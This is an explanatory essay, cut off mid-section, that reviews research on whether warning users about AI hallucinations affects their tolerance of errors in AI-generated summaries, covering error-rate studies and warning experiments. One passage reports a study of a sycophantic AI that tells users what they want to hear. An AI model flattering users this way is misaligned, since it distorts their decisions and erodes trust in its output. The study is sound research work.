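# Does warning people about AI hallucinations make them more tolerant of errors in AI-generated summaries?

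## Errors in AI summaries, and what it means to tolerate them

An AI summary is a short text that a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini) writes from longer material, such as a report, a meeting transcript or a few web pages. Many people read these summaries without asking for them, because Google places them above its search results. The summaries save time but also contain mistakes, which read as smoothly as the text around them.

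Companies and teachers often warn people about these mistakes, but the effect of a warning isn't obvious. Someone who expects errors may forgive them, look for them, correct them, or soon forget the warning and carry on as before. Only some of these reactions are welcome, but in ordinary speech "tolerance" can mean nearly any of them, so the term needs a clear definition before the experiments make sense.

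### How a summary goes wrong

Researchers call a language model's statement a hallucination when it sounds plausible but is false or unsupported by its source. Hallucinations occur because a model writes by predicting the next likely word from statistical patterns in its training data. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that they will persist as long as models work this way, even in tools that search the web before they answer.

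A summary can be checked against its source document. A faithfulness error is a hallucination in a summary, meaning that the summary contradicts the document or adds something the document does not contain. Whether the summary is true is a separate question. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries in which experts marked the errors by hand, gives the example of a passage that describes water as having a smell. A summary of that passage that says "water is odorless" is unfaithful, even though the statement is true.

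An invented example shows the main ways of going wrong. Here is a notice from a town council:

> The council will close Mill Road pool for six weeks from 3 March to repair the roof. Lessons for under-fives will move to Eastfield pool. Of the 60 parents who answered a survey at Mill Road, 41 said they would make the journey. Eastfield has no step-free changing room.

And here is a summary of it:

> Mill Road pool will close for eight weeks from 3 March for repairs to the roof and the boiler. Lessons for under-fives will move to Eastfield pool, and most local families are happy to travel there.

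"Eight weeks" contradicts the six weeks in the notice. Bao and colleagues call this an intrinsic error. The boiler is an unsupported addition, or extrinsic error, because the notice doesn't mention one. Even if the council really is replacing the boiler, the summary should not include it. "Most local families are happy to travel" overgeneralises from 41 parents at one pool to most families in the area, and it turns a willingness to make the journey into happiness about it. The summary also leaves out the changing room, which is the most important detail in the notice for a parent in a wheelchair. An omission is not a hallucination, because it adds no false statement, but it can mislead just as badly.

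Some of these errors are harder to catch than others. Anyone with the notice open can spot the wrong number of weeks. To be sure the notice doesn't support the claim about the boiler, a reader has to check all of it, which would be a lot of work with a forty-page report. The omission leaves no trace in the summary. Whether the summary overgeneralises is partly a matter of opinion, which makes such errors hard to count. Bao and colleagues had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations. When the annotators worked alone, their agreement on some batches was no better than chance, and it rose only after they discussed the cases, which ordinary users don't get to do.

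### How common the errors are

The best-known recent figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 AI answers to a shared set of 30 news questions, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and an issue of some kind in 81%.

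The 45% figure combines different faults. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and include answers that gave no source. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, and missing context in 14%. The 20% figure is more relevant to somebody worried that the text is wrong. Gemini also raises the total. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, against 30% to 37% for the other three assistants, but sourcing accounted for nearly all of that gap. The rate of accuracy problems was between 18% and 22% for all four.

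The journalists tested the free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash; Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity ran on default models that the EBU does not identify. These systems are now old, and ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5 by the time the results came out in October 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the 45% in July 2026, but that figure describes the assistants of a year earlier. There were already signs of improvement in the answers that BBC journalists rated, where the share with significant issues fell from 51% in a first round, with answers from December 2024, to 37% in the second. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%.

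In a newer study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results, between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited. Human annotators checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. Overall, 11.0% of claims were not supported by the cited pages. Petrova (2026) brought this figure to a wider public as "one in nine" in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*.

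Most of that 11.0% comes from the 7.0% of claims that no cited page mentioned. One overview, for instance, said that AXS was selling tickets for the Coachella festival, but none of its sources named AXS. A cited page contradicted another 2.7% of claims. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while the source described a loop around it with no orbit. For the last 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other. Xu and colleagues confusingly label the 7.0% "omitted", meaning that the sources omit the claim. They did not count what the overviews left out, so the study does not show how often overviews omit information from their sources.

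The 11.0% rate may be too high because the checking program could not read social media and video pages, which Google cites fairly often. If those pages supported every claim that might have relied on them, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. The program may also have misjudged weather forecasts, since the cited pages had often changed by the time it fetched them. Even at 5.3%, though, users would routinely encounter errors.

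The 11% figure for Google's overviews and the 45% figure for the news assistants are not directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues counted faulty claims and the EBU counted faulty answers. An average overview contains about 13 claims, and 58% of overviews had at least one claim without support. The studies also used different questions. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, more than half of them about sport, while the EBU asked about current affairs.

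In one test of Google's AI Overviews, a newer model gave more correct answers than its predecessor, but the linked pages confirmed a smaller share of them. Xu and colleagues could identify the model behind the overviews only as a custom version of Gemini, but The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* covers that test, which ran before and after the upgrade from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches for the *New York Times*, in two rounds, using short factual questions with known answers. AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. The linked pages did not confirm 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes". Still, Oumi reports that about half of all overviews contained facts that the cited sources did not support, which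 is not far from the 58% that Xu and colleagues' data give.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries of whole documents with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Readers scored them blind on a five-point scale. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence. Mistakes are harder to find in a coherent summary because the reader has few reasons to stop and check.

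### What people get told

A briefing is any information about a tool's errors that a person gets before using its output. The term covers some very different things.

The lightest warning is a one-off notice that the summaries may contain errors, given on a sign-up screen or by an experimenter at the start of a session. A disclaimer has much the same content but stays in the product and appears every time. Google's reads "AI responses may include mistakes", according to The Decoder. It gives no error rate, so it cannot help a user decide how much checking is worthwhile. In 2025, Shao described the effect of such small disclaimers on public trust as unknown.

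An explanation of why errors occur goes a step further. A user who understands that the model predicts likely words has some reason to suspect the boiler, since notices about building repairs often mention roofs and boilers together. A worked example shows the user a real error next to the source, like the swimming pool notice above. A course takes hours or weeks and usually includes practice. Courses teach AI literacy, the knowledge and skills a person needs to use AI systems and judge their output. The EBU calls for work at both ends of this range. It commits its members to AI literacy and wants AI companies to do more to highlight the likelihood of errors.

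A one-line notice and a course differ in both content and timing, so an experiment with one is weak evidence about the other. The notice is on the screen while the person reads the summary, whereas the person may have taken the course months earlier.

### What studies measure afterwards

Marta, a hypothetical user, runs a swimming group for parents of small children. An AI tool sends her the faulty summary of the council's notice, and she has to tell the other parents about the closure.

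Suppose Marta notices that "eight weeks" is wrong. If she still values or uses the tool, she is tolerating the error. She has to notice the error to tolerate it. If she is annoyed because the summary is worse than she expected, that is disappointment. Disappointment usually comes with less tolerance, but it doesn't have to. Marta can be cross with the tool and still keep it because she has no time to read council notices.

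What Marta does about the error is also a separate matter. Willingness to correct is whether she tells a researcher that she would fix mistakes in the output, while actual correction is changing the eight to a six. Experiments often measure willingness because questionnaires are cheap, but the answers might make people look more careful than they are. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, as Marta would if she passed the claim about the boiler on to thirty parents as fact.

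Suppose Marta has been briefed on AI errors. She might think "fair enough, these tools slip up", open the notice, fix the number of weeks, delete the mention of the boiler and keep using the tool. Or she might have the same thought, see that the number looks odd, decide that nobody expects perfection from a machine, and forward the summary unchanged. She could give identical answers on a satisfaction questionnaire in either case. In both, she is more tolerant and less disappointed than she would have been without the briefing, and she might even say she is willing to correct errors. But the parents get the right dates only in the first case.

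A briefing can also make a reader more suspicious, which is not necessarily an improvement. She may doubt everything more without getting better at telling accurate statements from false ones. That ability is called discernment, and one simple way to measure it is to subtract the share of false statements she accepts from the share of accurate statements she accepts.

Suppose Marta's summaries contain 90 accurate statements and 10 false ones over a year, a little better than the rate Xu and colleagues found. Without a briefing, she accepts 81 of the accurate statements (90%) and 6 of the false ones (60%), so her discernment is 30 points. After a briefing, she accepts 54 of the accurate statements (60%) and 3 of the false ones (30%). Her overreliance has halved, but her discernment is still 30 points. She believes less of everything without being any better at telling accurate statements from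 false ones, and she now rejects 36 accurate statements a year, up from 9. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a false statement would do her compared with the trouble of a wasted check. It probably isn't for pool dates, but it might be for the dose of a child's medicine.

Ideally, a briefing produces calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the tool is on the task at hand. Becoming more tolerant may move Marta closer to that or further from it. Tolerance is an improvement if she used to reject a mostly accurate tool after one mistake. But if she used to check the dates and has stopped, the change is for the worse, and a study that measured only her feelings about the tool would miss it.

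Researchers disagree about how warnings affect users. Some say a warning makes users more tolerant, because people who expect errors are less disappointed by them. Others say it makes users more critical, so they trust the output less and look harder for faults. Still others say it changes little, because users already know that AI makes mistakes or ignore the warning, and keep using the tool as before.

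## The case that briefing makes users more tolerant

Most software either works or visibly breaks, and many people expect the same of AI tools. A wrong date in a fluent summary therefore disappoints them, and some give up on a tool that was saving them time. On the tolerance view, this is easy to prevent by telling people beforehand that the summaries contain some mistakes. The first wrong date is then roughly what they expected, so they keep using the tool. They may also come to see fixing its mistakes as a normal part of using it, much as an editor does with a colleague's first draft.

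### Satisfaction as a gap

The idea has a formal version, expectation-confirmation theory, which began in research on consumers. Richard Oliver published the best-known account in 1980, and Anol Bhattacherjee adapted it to computer systems in 2001. As Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, summarise it, people's satisfaction with a system and their acceptance of it depend on the difference between what they expected and what they experienced. In its simplest form:

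*satisfaction = perceived performance − expectation*

If the result is negative, the user is disappointed. Only perceived performance counts, so an unnoticed error can't disappoint anyone.

Suppose Marta, who runs the swimming group, is rating the council summary, which deserves 6 out of 10. The table gives invented scores for when nobody briefs her, when somebody briefs her honestly, and when somebody makes the tool sound worse than it is.

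| | She expects | Gap if she sees a 6 | Score she sees if expectation pulls it halfway | Gap then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 9 | −3 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Honest briefing | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Exaggerated briefing | 3 | +3 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

The first two columns of numbers illustrate the tolerance view. The summary is the same each time, but Marta is disappointed only if nobody has briefed her. An honest briefing prevents that disappointment, but she would be pleasantly surprised only if someone had undersold the tool.

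The last two columns add a rival effect called assimilation, in which people's judgements drift towards what they expected. Here Marta's score moves halfway towards her expectation. An honest briefing still removes her disappointment, but it also lowers the score she gives the summary from 7.5 to 6. A researcher who asked whether she was disappointed would conclude that the briefing had helped, while one who asked how good the summary was would conclude that it had somewhat harmed the tool's reputation.

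There is evidence for assimilation. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, cite earlier work in which people rated an interactive system higher after reading a positive review of it and lower after a negative one. *From Expectation to Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern in two experiments with a combined sample of 1,260, where higher expectations led to better ratings for suggestions of equal quality. Morabito (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, concludes that people who have just used a language model are still rating what they heard about it. If this effect is strong enough, a briefing makes users think less of the summaries, which would count against the view that it makes them more tolerant.

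### A meeting assistant that was wrong half the time

Kocielnik and colleagues ran the best-known test of the idea well before ChatGPT. Their tool, Scheduling Assistant, looked like an Outlook inbox and highlighted sentences in emails that it classed as meeting requests. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut to the calendar. In pretests, people expected the tool to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers fixed its accuracy at 50% to disappoint most users.

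They then designed three short introductions for people to see before starting work:

- An accuracy indicator showed a half-filled gauge and stated the figure of 50%.
- An explanation described how the assistant looks for meeting-related phrases in each sentence, with four examples, one of which it arguably got wrong.
- A slider offered a choice between fewer highlights, with some requests missed, and more highlights, with some false alarms.

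The first experiment tested whether these introductions changed expectations. Among the 116 people who passed an attention check, those who had seen the gauge estimated the assistant's accuracy at about 68%, compared with 79% for those who hadn't. The gauge lowered expectations, but people who had just read that the assistant was right half the time still expected it to do considerably better than that.

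In the second experiment, 325 people (again after exclusions) worked through 20 emails with the help of one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions were right on ten emails and wrong on ten. The over-eager version made eight false highlights and missed two requests, while the cautious version made two false highlights and missed eight requests.

Like many designers, Kocielnik and colleagues wrongly expected people to prefer the cautious version. Users estimated that the over-eager version was about 71% accurate and the cautious one about 58%. They also accepted the over-eager version more readily, rating it 5.65 against 5.12 on a seven-point scale that averaged five questions, such as whether they would use the assistant or recommend it. The assistant made different mistakes for the two groups, but the groups were told nothing different about which mistakes it would avoid.

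The researchers' explanation is that some errors take more work to fix than others. Users can ignore a false highlight, but if the system misses a request, they have to read the email more carefully and type the meeting into the calendar by hand. Most errors in summaries, like the boiler in Marta's, also take more work, because readers have to go back to the source to find them.

The introductions helped only with the cautious version. Acceptance of that version averaged 4.56 among people who had seen no introduction and 5.23 among people who had seen one of the three. Satisfaction was also higher with an introduction, at 4.43 compared with 3.86. For the over-eager version, the introductions made no significant difference to either measure. Kocielnik and colleagues take this as a sign that setting expectations works as intended, because the over-eager version already roughly met people's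 expectations and so there was no disappointment to prevent.

That fits the theory, but the result is fragile. Across both versions, the introductions had no significant effect (5.40 against 5.25). The benefit appeared only when the researchers split the sample, and the comparison group for the cautious version had just 23 people. Of the individual introductions, the slider had the clearest effect, but it isn't really a warning, since it also gives people a feeling of control. The gauge, the closest thing here to an honest forecast, had a weaker effect that fell short of the usual threshold for significance. The explanation had no significant effect on its own.

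Still, people looked at these introductions for only about 15 seconds on average, so even a modest benefit would take little of their time. It would also not require deceiving them. Earlier marketing studies had mostly shifted expectations through deception, for instance by showing people only the good reviews or only the bad ones, and regular users of a tool would eventually notice that.

The introductions made people like the cautious assistant more, but made no significant difference to how accurately or quickly they handled the emails. That is a success for a company worried about losing customers, but it is little evidence that tolerant users will also be careful.

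### Underselling a chatbot

In a more drastic test of expectations, Khadpe and colleagues asked people to plan a holiday from Montreal with a chatbot, and told most of them what the bot was "modeled after". Two of the descriptions suggested low competence ("toddler" and "inexperienced teenager") and two suggested high competence ("trained professional travel assistant" and "shrewd travel executive"). A control group got no description. The chatbot was in fact one of five customer-support workers, who did not know which description the participant had seen, so all participants got human-level service.

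The analysis covered 140 people. Before the chat, people given a low-competence description of the bot expected it to be less usable than those given a high-competence description did (2.41 against 3.10 on a five-point scale). After the chat, the low-competence group rated it more usable (4.02 against 3.58). That group was also more willing to keep using the bot, by a larger margin (4.25 against 3.42). The words in the chat logs did not differ significantly between the groups, so the conversations probably don't explain the ratings.

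This is the opposite of assimilation, because people reacted to the contrast between how competent they were told the bot would be and how it performed. The same experiment gave some support to assimilation for warmth, since people were more willing to cooperate with a bot whose description had sounded warm. Evidently both effects exist, and which is stronger depends on what the description leads people to expect.

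The experiment belongs in the bottom row of Marta's table, though it is often tempting to cite it in support of briefings. The service was good, and on average even the people given high-competence descriptions found it more usable than they had expected. Khadpe and colleagues write that users forgive more when they expect less, but these users had little to forgive. The workers' main shortcoming was having to admit ignorance when a question went beyond their database of flights and hotels. People warmed to a bot that exceeded low expectations, but the experiment didn't test whether they would tolerate one that made the mistakes they had been told to expect, which is what matters for briefings on hallucinations.

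How far the briefing lowers expectations also matters. A follow-up with 120 new participants tested five descriptions of increasing competence. "Toddler" scored 4.42 for willingness to continue, and "trained professional" scored 3.35. Only "toddler" stood out, as "young student" and "recent graduate" scored about the same as "trained professional". Saying that AI can make mistakes is much milder than comparing the tool to a toddler, so on these results it might not make users much more tolerant.

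Underselling a bot can also put people off using it, as Khadpe and colleagues found in a third study. They showed 80 new people one of the original four descriptions, without any chat, and asked how likely they were to try the bot and to use it in the long term. Answers averaged 1.5 out of 5 for the low-competence descriptions and 2.95 for the high-competence ones. The researchers also asked how likely people were to cooperate with the bot and to tolerate its errors. Answers to those two questions, taken together, averaged 1.58 for the low-competence descriptions and 2.80 for the high-competence ones. So before any use, describing the bot as less competent made people less tolerant, if anything.

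This drawback may be small for Google's overviews, which appear whether or not anybody wants them. It would be larger for a meeting summariser that staff can leave switched off. As a compromise, Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people with a competent image, then lowering their expectations as soon as the conversation starts, for example by having the bot mention that it is still learning. They did not test this.

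### The missing experiment on summaries

A direct test would brief half the participants, give everyone AI summaries that contain errors, and compare the two groups' attitudes, disappointment and willingness to correct the errors. No such experiment seems to have been published as of December 2026, so any percentage quoted for how much a briefing softens people's reactions to a faulty summary probably comes from a study of another task.

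Borrowing evidence from related studies is risky here because warnings can affect several things at once. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review, describes an experiment in which open communication about uncertainty made people less ready to accept false medical information from an AI. That finding is about belief, and someone who rejects a false statement may still be happy with the tool that produced it or may stop using it.

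The experiment would not be hard to run. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes one with a similar structure, in which 669 people worked with AI-written paragraphs about their own political opinions. Some of them first had to acknowledge a pop-up notice about how AI distorts such writing, and the researchers recorded who edited the paragraph. But a paragraph of opinion has no source document to check it against, so someone would have to repeat the experiment with summaries and record which errors people corrected.

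The evidence on summaries comes from interviews and user tests without an unbriefed group. Some of the people who tried *Marvista* (2022), a news-reading tool, noticed inaccuracies in its AI summaries but still found the summaries useful. They knew that such summaries had limits, and said they would rely on their own when the AI's was wrong. This is the best kind of tolerance, but only a handful of people reported it, and they were describing their own good habits.

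In interviews for *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization* (2022), participants worried that they would lack the confidence to correct an AI summary when it was wrong. One thought most people would go along with it, as they would with an authority. Another hesitated to make big edits because it felt like going against the AI. A briefing might help people like these by giving them permission to disagree, but knowing that a summary may contain errors would not necessarily make them confident that a particular sentence is wrong.

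Software engineers seem to accept imperfect AI output more easily. In *Perfection Not Required?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021) showed 11 of them a tool that translated code between programming languages and told them that its translations "may be imperfect". The warning was mild, since the tool's first choice was correct in only 35% of cases in its developers' own Java-to-Python tests. The engineers worried about quality but were broadly willing to use the output, because it would go through the same review and testing as a colleague's code. Their tolerance depended on a routine for catching mistakes, which they had before anyone briefed them. Marta has no such routine for checking the summary before it reaches the thirty parents.

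Weisz and colleagues also cite a 2003 experiment on automated aids by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, which is probably the best historical support for explaining errors to users. People who saw an aid make mistakes came to distrust it unless they were told why it might err. But the explanation also made them trust and rely on the aid more when it didn't deserve it. If that carries over to summaries, a good explanation of hallucinations could keep people using the tool but also make them more likely to believe its errors.

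### How users live with the errors

Outside the laboratory, people usually learn about hallucinations by encountering them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 187 used language models. Most (82%) already knew about hallucinations, and 68% said they had encountered some.

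When asked how this had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a considerable loss. Ryser and colleagues conclude that users adjusted their trust to the task instead of withdrawing it altogether. One participant trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong" and 70–80% when the answer had to be right. Of the users, 51% said they checked outputs selectively, 38% said they always checked and 11% said they never did.

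Selective mistrust is roughly what supporters of the tolerance view would hope for, and the survey found signs of it. One participant had become a bit suspicious but used ChatGPT no less than before, and another remarked that it makes mistakes just as people do. But "no general loss of trust" is a generous description of a sample in which about half lost some trust and nearly a third lost a lot. The survey also relied on participants' own accounts, which were sometimes inconsistent. Some said that they verified everything and then admitted to relying uncritically on AI summaries, where they needed to be more suspicious.

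The survey in effect briefed participants by accident, because it showed them an example of a hallucination. At least two people who hadn't known about the problem immediately lost trust. One, who had been having a lot of texts summarised, wrote "Damn, now I have even less trust" and wondered about giving up ChatGPT altogether. Two reactions prove little, but they do suggest that timing matters. A briefing lowers expectations if it comes before first use, but after months of unsuspecting use it casts doubt on all the summaries the person has already relied on.

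Ryser and colleagues do not compare trust between people who already knew about hallucinations and people who didn't, and a single survey can't show how anyone's reaction changes over time. Li, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, followed such a change closely, but in only one family. After interviewing 14 people, they sent daily AI summaries for three months to an 81-year-old woman and her son, who lived 20 minutes away. The summaries described her activity and health using data from a smartwatch and 33 sensors in her apartment.

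At first the mother enjoyed the errors. She opened the summary every morning partly to see "what kind of mistakes it made". But when the researchers went through several days with her, they found only one factual mistake, about whether she had gone back to sleep after 5:30 one morning. It bothered her that the summaries, though accurate sentence by sentence, made her look as if she never left home. She was forgiving when she could see a reason for a fault. When the summary called her night restful on a day she was ill, she said it wasn't the sensor's fault.

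By July she no longer found it fun. One summary recorded an afternoon nap when she had been at the doctor's. The researchers had recently told the model to pay more attention to her routine, and it had apparently filled in the nap from her usual schedule. She wrote to her son to correct the error, adding that perhaps the summary should just report that his mother had woken up alive. "I guess I just need to accept the inaccuracies," she told the researchers. She knew they did her no harm, but they still annoyed her.

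Her son took the message as a joke. He was used to the summaries by then and said "I know what to expect", which sums up the tolerance view. But he had less at stake, since the errors weren't about him, and he often couldn't spot them. His mother also knew what to expect, but expecting errors does little for a person who minds their effects. Li and colleagues attribute her change of mood to her growing sense that the summaries were really for her son, so that each error was now a false report about her to someone whose opinion mattered.

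She was both disappointed and tolerant. She opened the summaries on 96% of the days they arrived, and both she and her son asked to keep receiving them when the study ended. She could delete sentences before they reached him, but she deleted only ten in three months, and none in the first five weeks, when she was still enjoying the mistakes. At least one of the ten was a remark about her heart rate that might have worried him, so not all the deletions were corrections.

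Nobody briefed this family as part of an experiment, and one mother and son can't represent users in general. But the study does show expectations changing over time, which a one-off briefing can't adjust to. The early summaries missed the mother's outings altogether. After the researchers adjusted the system, it began to pick some of them up. Once she had seen it record one walk with the dog, she expected it to record all three, so she was disappointed even though the summaries had improved.

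## The case that briefing makes users more critical

People usually assume that what they read is true, a habit psychologists call the truth default. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people, unprompted, questioned whether information was true less than 10% of the time. The habit saves effort and does little harm as long as most of what people hear is true. A warning that a tool makes things up interrupts this habit by giving readers a reason to examine its output more closely. Supporters of warnings expect these readers to believe fewer false claims.

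Marta, who runs the swimming group, could become more critical in this way and still tolerate the tool's errors, so this view and the tolerance view might both be right.

However, a reader can doubt a sentence without checking it, or check it and miss the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, separates skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies measured reliance and few measured skepticism, so researchers have mostly had to infer doubt from changes in what people accept.

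### Warnings about false answers

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues published in 2024. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo write a genuine answer, a minor hallucination and a major one for each. In one set, the genuine answer described the sun as white when seen from space, the minor hallucination gave it a "pale violet hue", and the major one described it as neon green and claimed that the world's space agencies closely guarded this secret.

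The researchers asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of genuine and hallucinated answers. Some participants also saw the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Even without the warning, people rated the genuine answers as the most accurate and the major hallucinations as the least. The warning lowered their ratings of the hallucinations but did not significantly change their ratings of the genuine answers.

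Asking people to rate accuracy prompts them to doubt, so the participants in this experiment weren't reading as they normally would. A warning might have more effect on ordinary readers, because they still believe what they read by default, or less, because they are focused on finishing a job.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025) reports a similar result from an online experiment with 208 Korean adults. Warning participants about AI hallucination beforehand reduced their acceptance of AI-generated misinformation by 0.45 standard deviations. An effect of that size means the typical warned person accepts less misinformation than about two thirds of unwarned people. Acceptance of true information did not change detectably (p = 0.91), although an experiment this small could miss a drop of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation.

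The forewarning worked better on people who like effortful thinking than on people who don't. This makes sense, because readers given a general warning learn that something may be wrong but still have to find out what. Such warnings may therefore work less well for summaries, which people often read to save effort.

A warning that names the specific problem leaves users less to do than a general one. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) compared the two kinds of warning in a pilot study with 18 participants. Everyone answered the same 18 multiple-choice questions about American history with the help of AI responses. Six responses were accurate, six contained subtle errors or biased language, and six contained errors that the researchers thought people could clearly detect. One group of participants got no warning, a second got ChatGPT's standard warning that it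 can make mistakes, and a third got a warning tailored to the problem in each response.

When the response contained a subtle error, people answered 64% of questions correctly with no warning, 81% with the standard warning and 89% with the tailored warning. For the supposedly clear errors, the figures were 56%, 69% and 81%. With accurate responses, all three groups scored between 97% and 100%. The tailored group also reported the most trust in the system, so people can be critical of particular answers without thinking less of the tool.

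The numbers are far too small to settle anything, and oddly, the clear errors misled people more often than the subtle ones. A practical drawback of tailored warnings is that the system has to locate an error before it can warn anyone about it. One participant reasonably asked why it couldn't "just provide us the right answer".

### Less trust, much the same beliefs

Longer and more persuasive texts are harder to resist. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested several messages against a whole article. In their first experiment, most of the 603 American participants read a one-sided ChatGPT case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. A control group read about a retiring radio host. Some of the people who got the misleading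 article, and who knew that ChatGPT had written it, also read one of three messages:

- A trust boost, shown before the article, praised AI's access to human knowledge and the safeguards that companies had put in place.
- An explanation, also shown before the article, described how AI can reproduce human biases and make claims that are "outright false", because it cannot tell accurate information from inaccurate information.
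- A bare disclaimer, shown after the article, read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with seven statements, such as the claim that lower taxes for corporations and high earners would benefit all of society. They then rated their trust in AI-generated information.

Explaining why AI makes things up lowered people's general trust in it, but only slightly, accounting for less than 2% of the variation in trust between people. The other two messages, a trust boost and a disclaimer, had no significant effect on trust. None of the three messages changed how far the AI-written article swayed people's views. The data were nearly six times as likely if each message had no effect on persuasion as if it had one.

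In a second experiment with 620 new participants, the researchers filled the article with invented experts, conferences and statistics, and wrote a longer explanation that warned about these fabrications. The explanation again lowered trust in AI. It also reduced the article's influence by about 0.25 standard deviations, but this reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). A debunking shown after the article said that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading. It significantly reduced the article's influence, by 0.36 standard deviations, but was not significantly more effective than the explanation. When people got both, the article no longer had a detectable influence.

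Spearing and colleagues suspect that their participants knew too little economics to find the flaws, however suspicious they were. This is plausible, because a warning gives people a reason to doubt a claim about tax cuts and patents but not the knowledge to check it.

The measure may also have hidden some of the benefit, because a person can dismiss an invented professor and still think lower taxes are a good idea. The disclaimer was unlikely to work, since people saw it only after they had finished reading. That is too late to count as a briefing, so the disclaimer's failure is weak evidence against briefing.

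*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found the same split between opinion and influence. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a dilemma from their own lives with a sycophantic AI, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Banners disclosing the sycophancy made people see the AI as less objective but had little effect on how much it influenced them. A banner disclosing only that they were talking to an AI did not significantly change even their opinions of it.

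### Seeing the error and following it anyway

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) gave people a task they could do almost perfectly without help, so ignorance can't explain its results. Participants played doctors classifying images of tissue as healthy or diseased by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A pretend AI put a recommendation above each image. It was wrong on 10 of the 60 images, always those with one particular mix of cells.

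In their second experiment, all 198 participants read that AI can help reduce human error. Half of them also read that such tools can be biased or make "erroneous recommendations". On the images where the AI was wrong, the warned participants made mistakes about 17% of the time, compared with about 30% for the others. Afterwards, 93% of the warned participants reported noticing errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of the unwarned.

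Those two percentages describe what people remembered noticing after the task. Most unwarned people noticed errors too, yet the unwarned group still made mistakes on nearly a third of the images where the AI was wrong. So noticing that an AI makes errors is not enough to stop people following it.

A third experiment, with 243 people, was less encouraging. Among warned participants, 84.9% noticed errors, compared with 81.3% of unwarned participants. While the AI was giving advice, warned participants made mistakes on 32% of the images it got wrong and unwarned participants on 35%, a difference that was not significant. A group that worked without the AI made mistakes on only 4% of the same kind of image.

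Vicente and Matute found more benefit from the warning after they switched the AI off. Warned participants then made mistakes on 15% of the critical images and unwarned participants on 24%, compared with 6% for people who had never had the AI's help. The researchers conclude that the warning helped stop people from adopting the AI's bias, because the unwarned group did significantly worse than the unassisted group and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens this conclusion.

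How the warning presents the error rate may matter too. In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some got no figure. The groups' error rates on the critical images were 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively. Only the difference between "20% wrong" and no figure was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. By then, students without a figure had begun to follow the AI more, while those who had read "20% wrong" were as cautious as at the start. The students without a figure followed the AI's errors even though they gave the most accurate estimate of how often it was wrong.

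### Telling suspicion from discernment

Signal detection theory, a method that grew out of research on radar operators, gives separate measures of discernment and general suspicion.

Suppose that each statement in a summary strikes Marta as more or less dubious. False statements strike her as more dubious on average, but there is a lot of overlap, because some accurate statements sound odd and some false ones sound fine. She flags every statement that seems more dubious than a certain cut-off. Her sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average false statement and the average accurate one, measured in standard deviations. If it is zero, she can't tell them apart. Her response criterion, *c*, is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A lower *c* means a more suspicious reader. The formulas are:

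*d′ = z(share of false statements flagged) − z(share of accurate statements flagged)*

*c = −½ × [z(share of false statements flagged) + z(share of accurate statements flagged)]*

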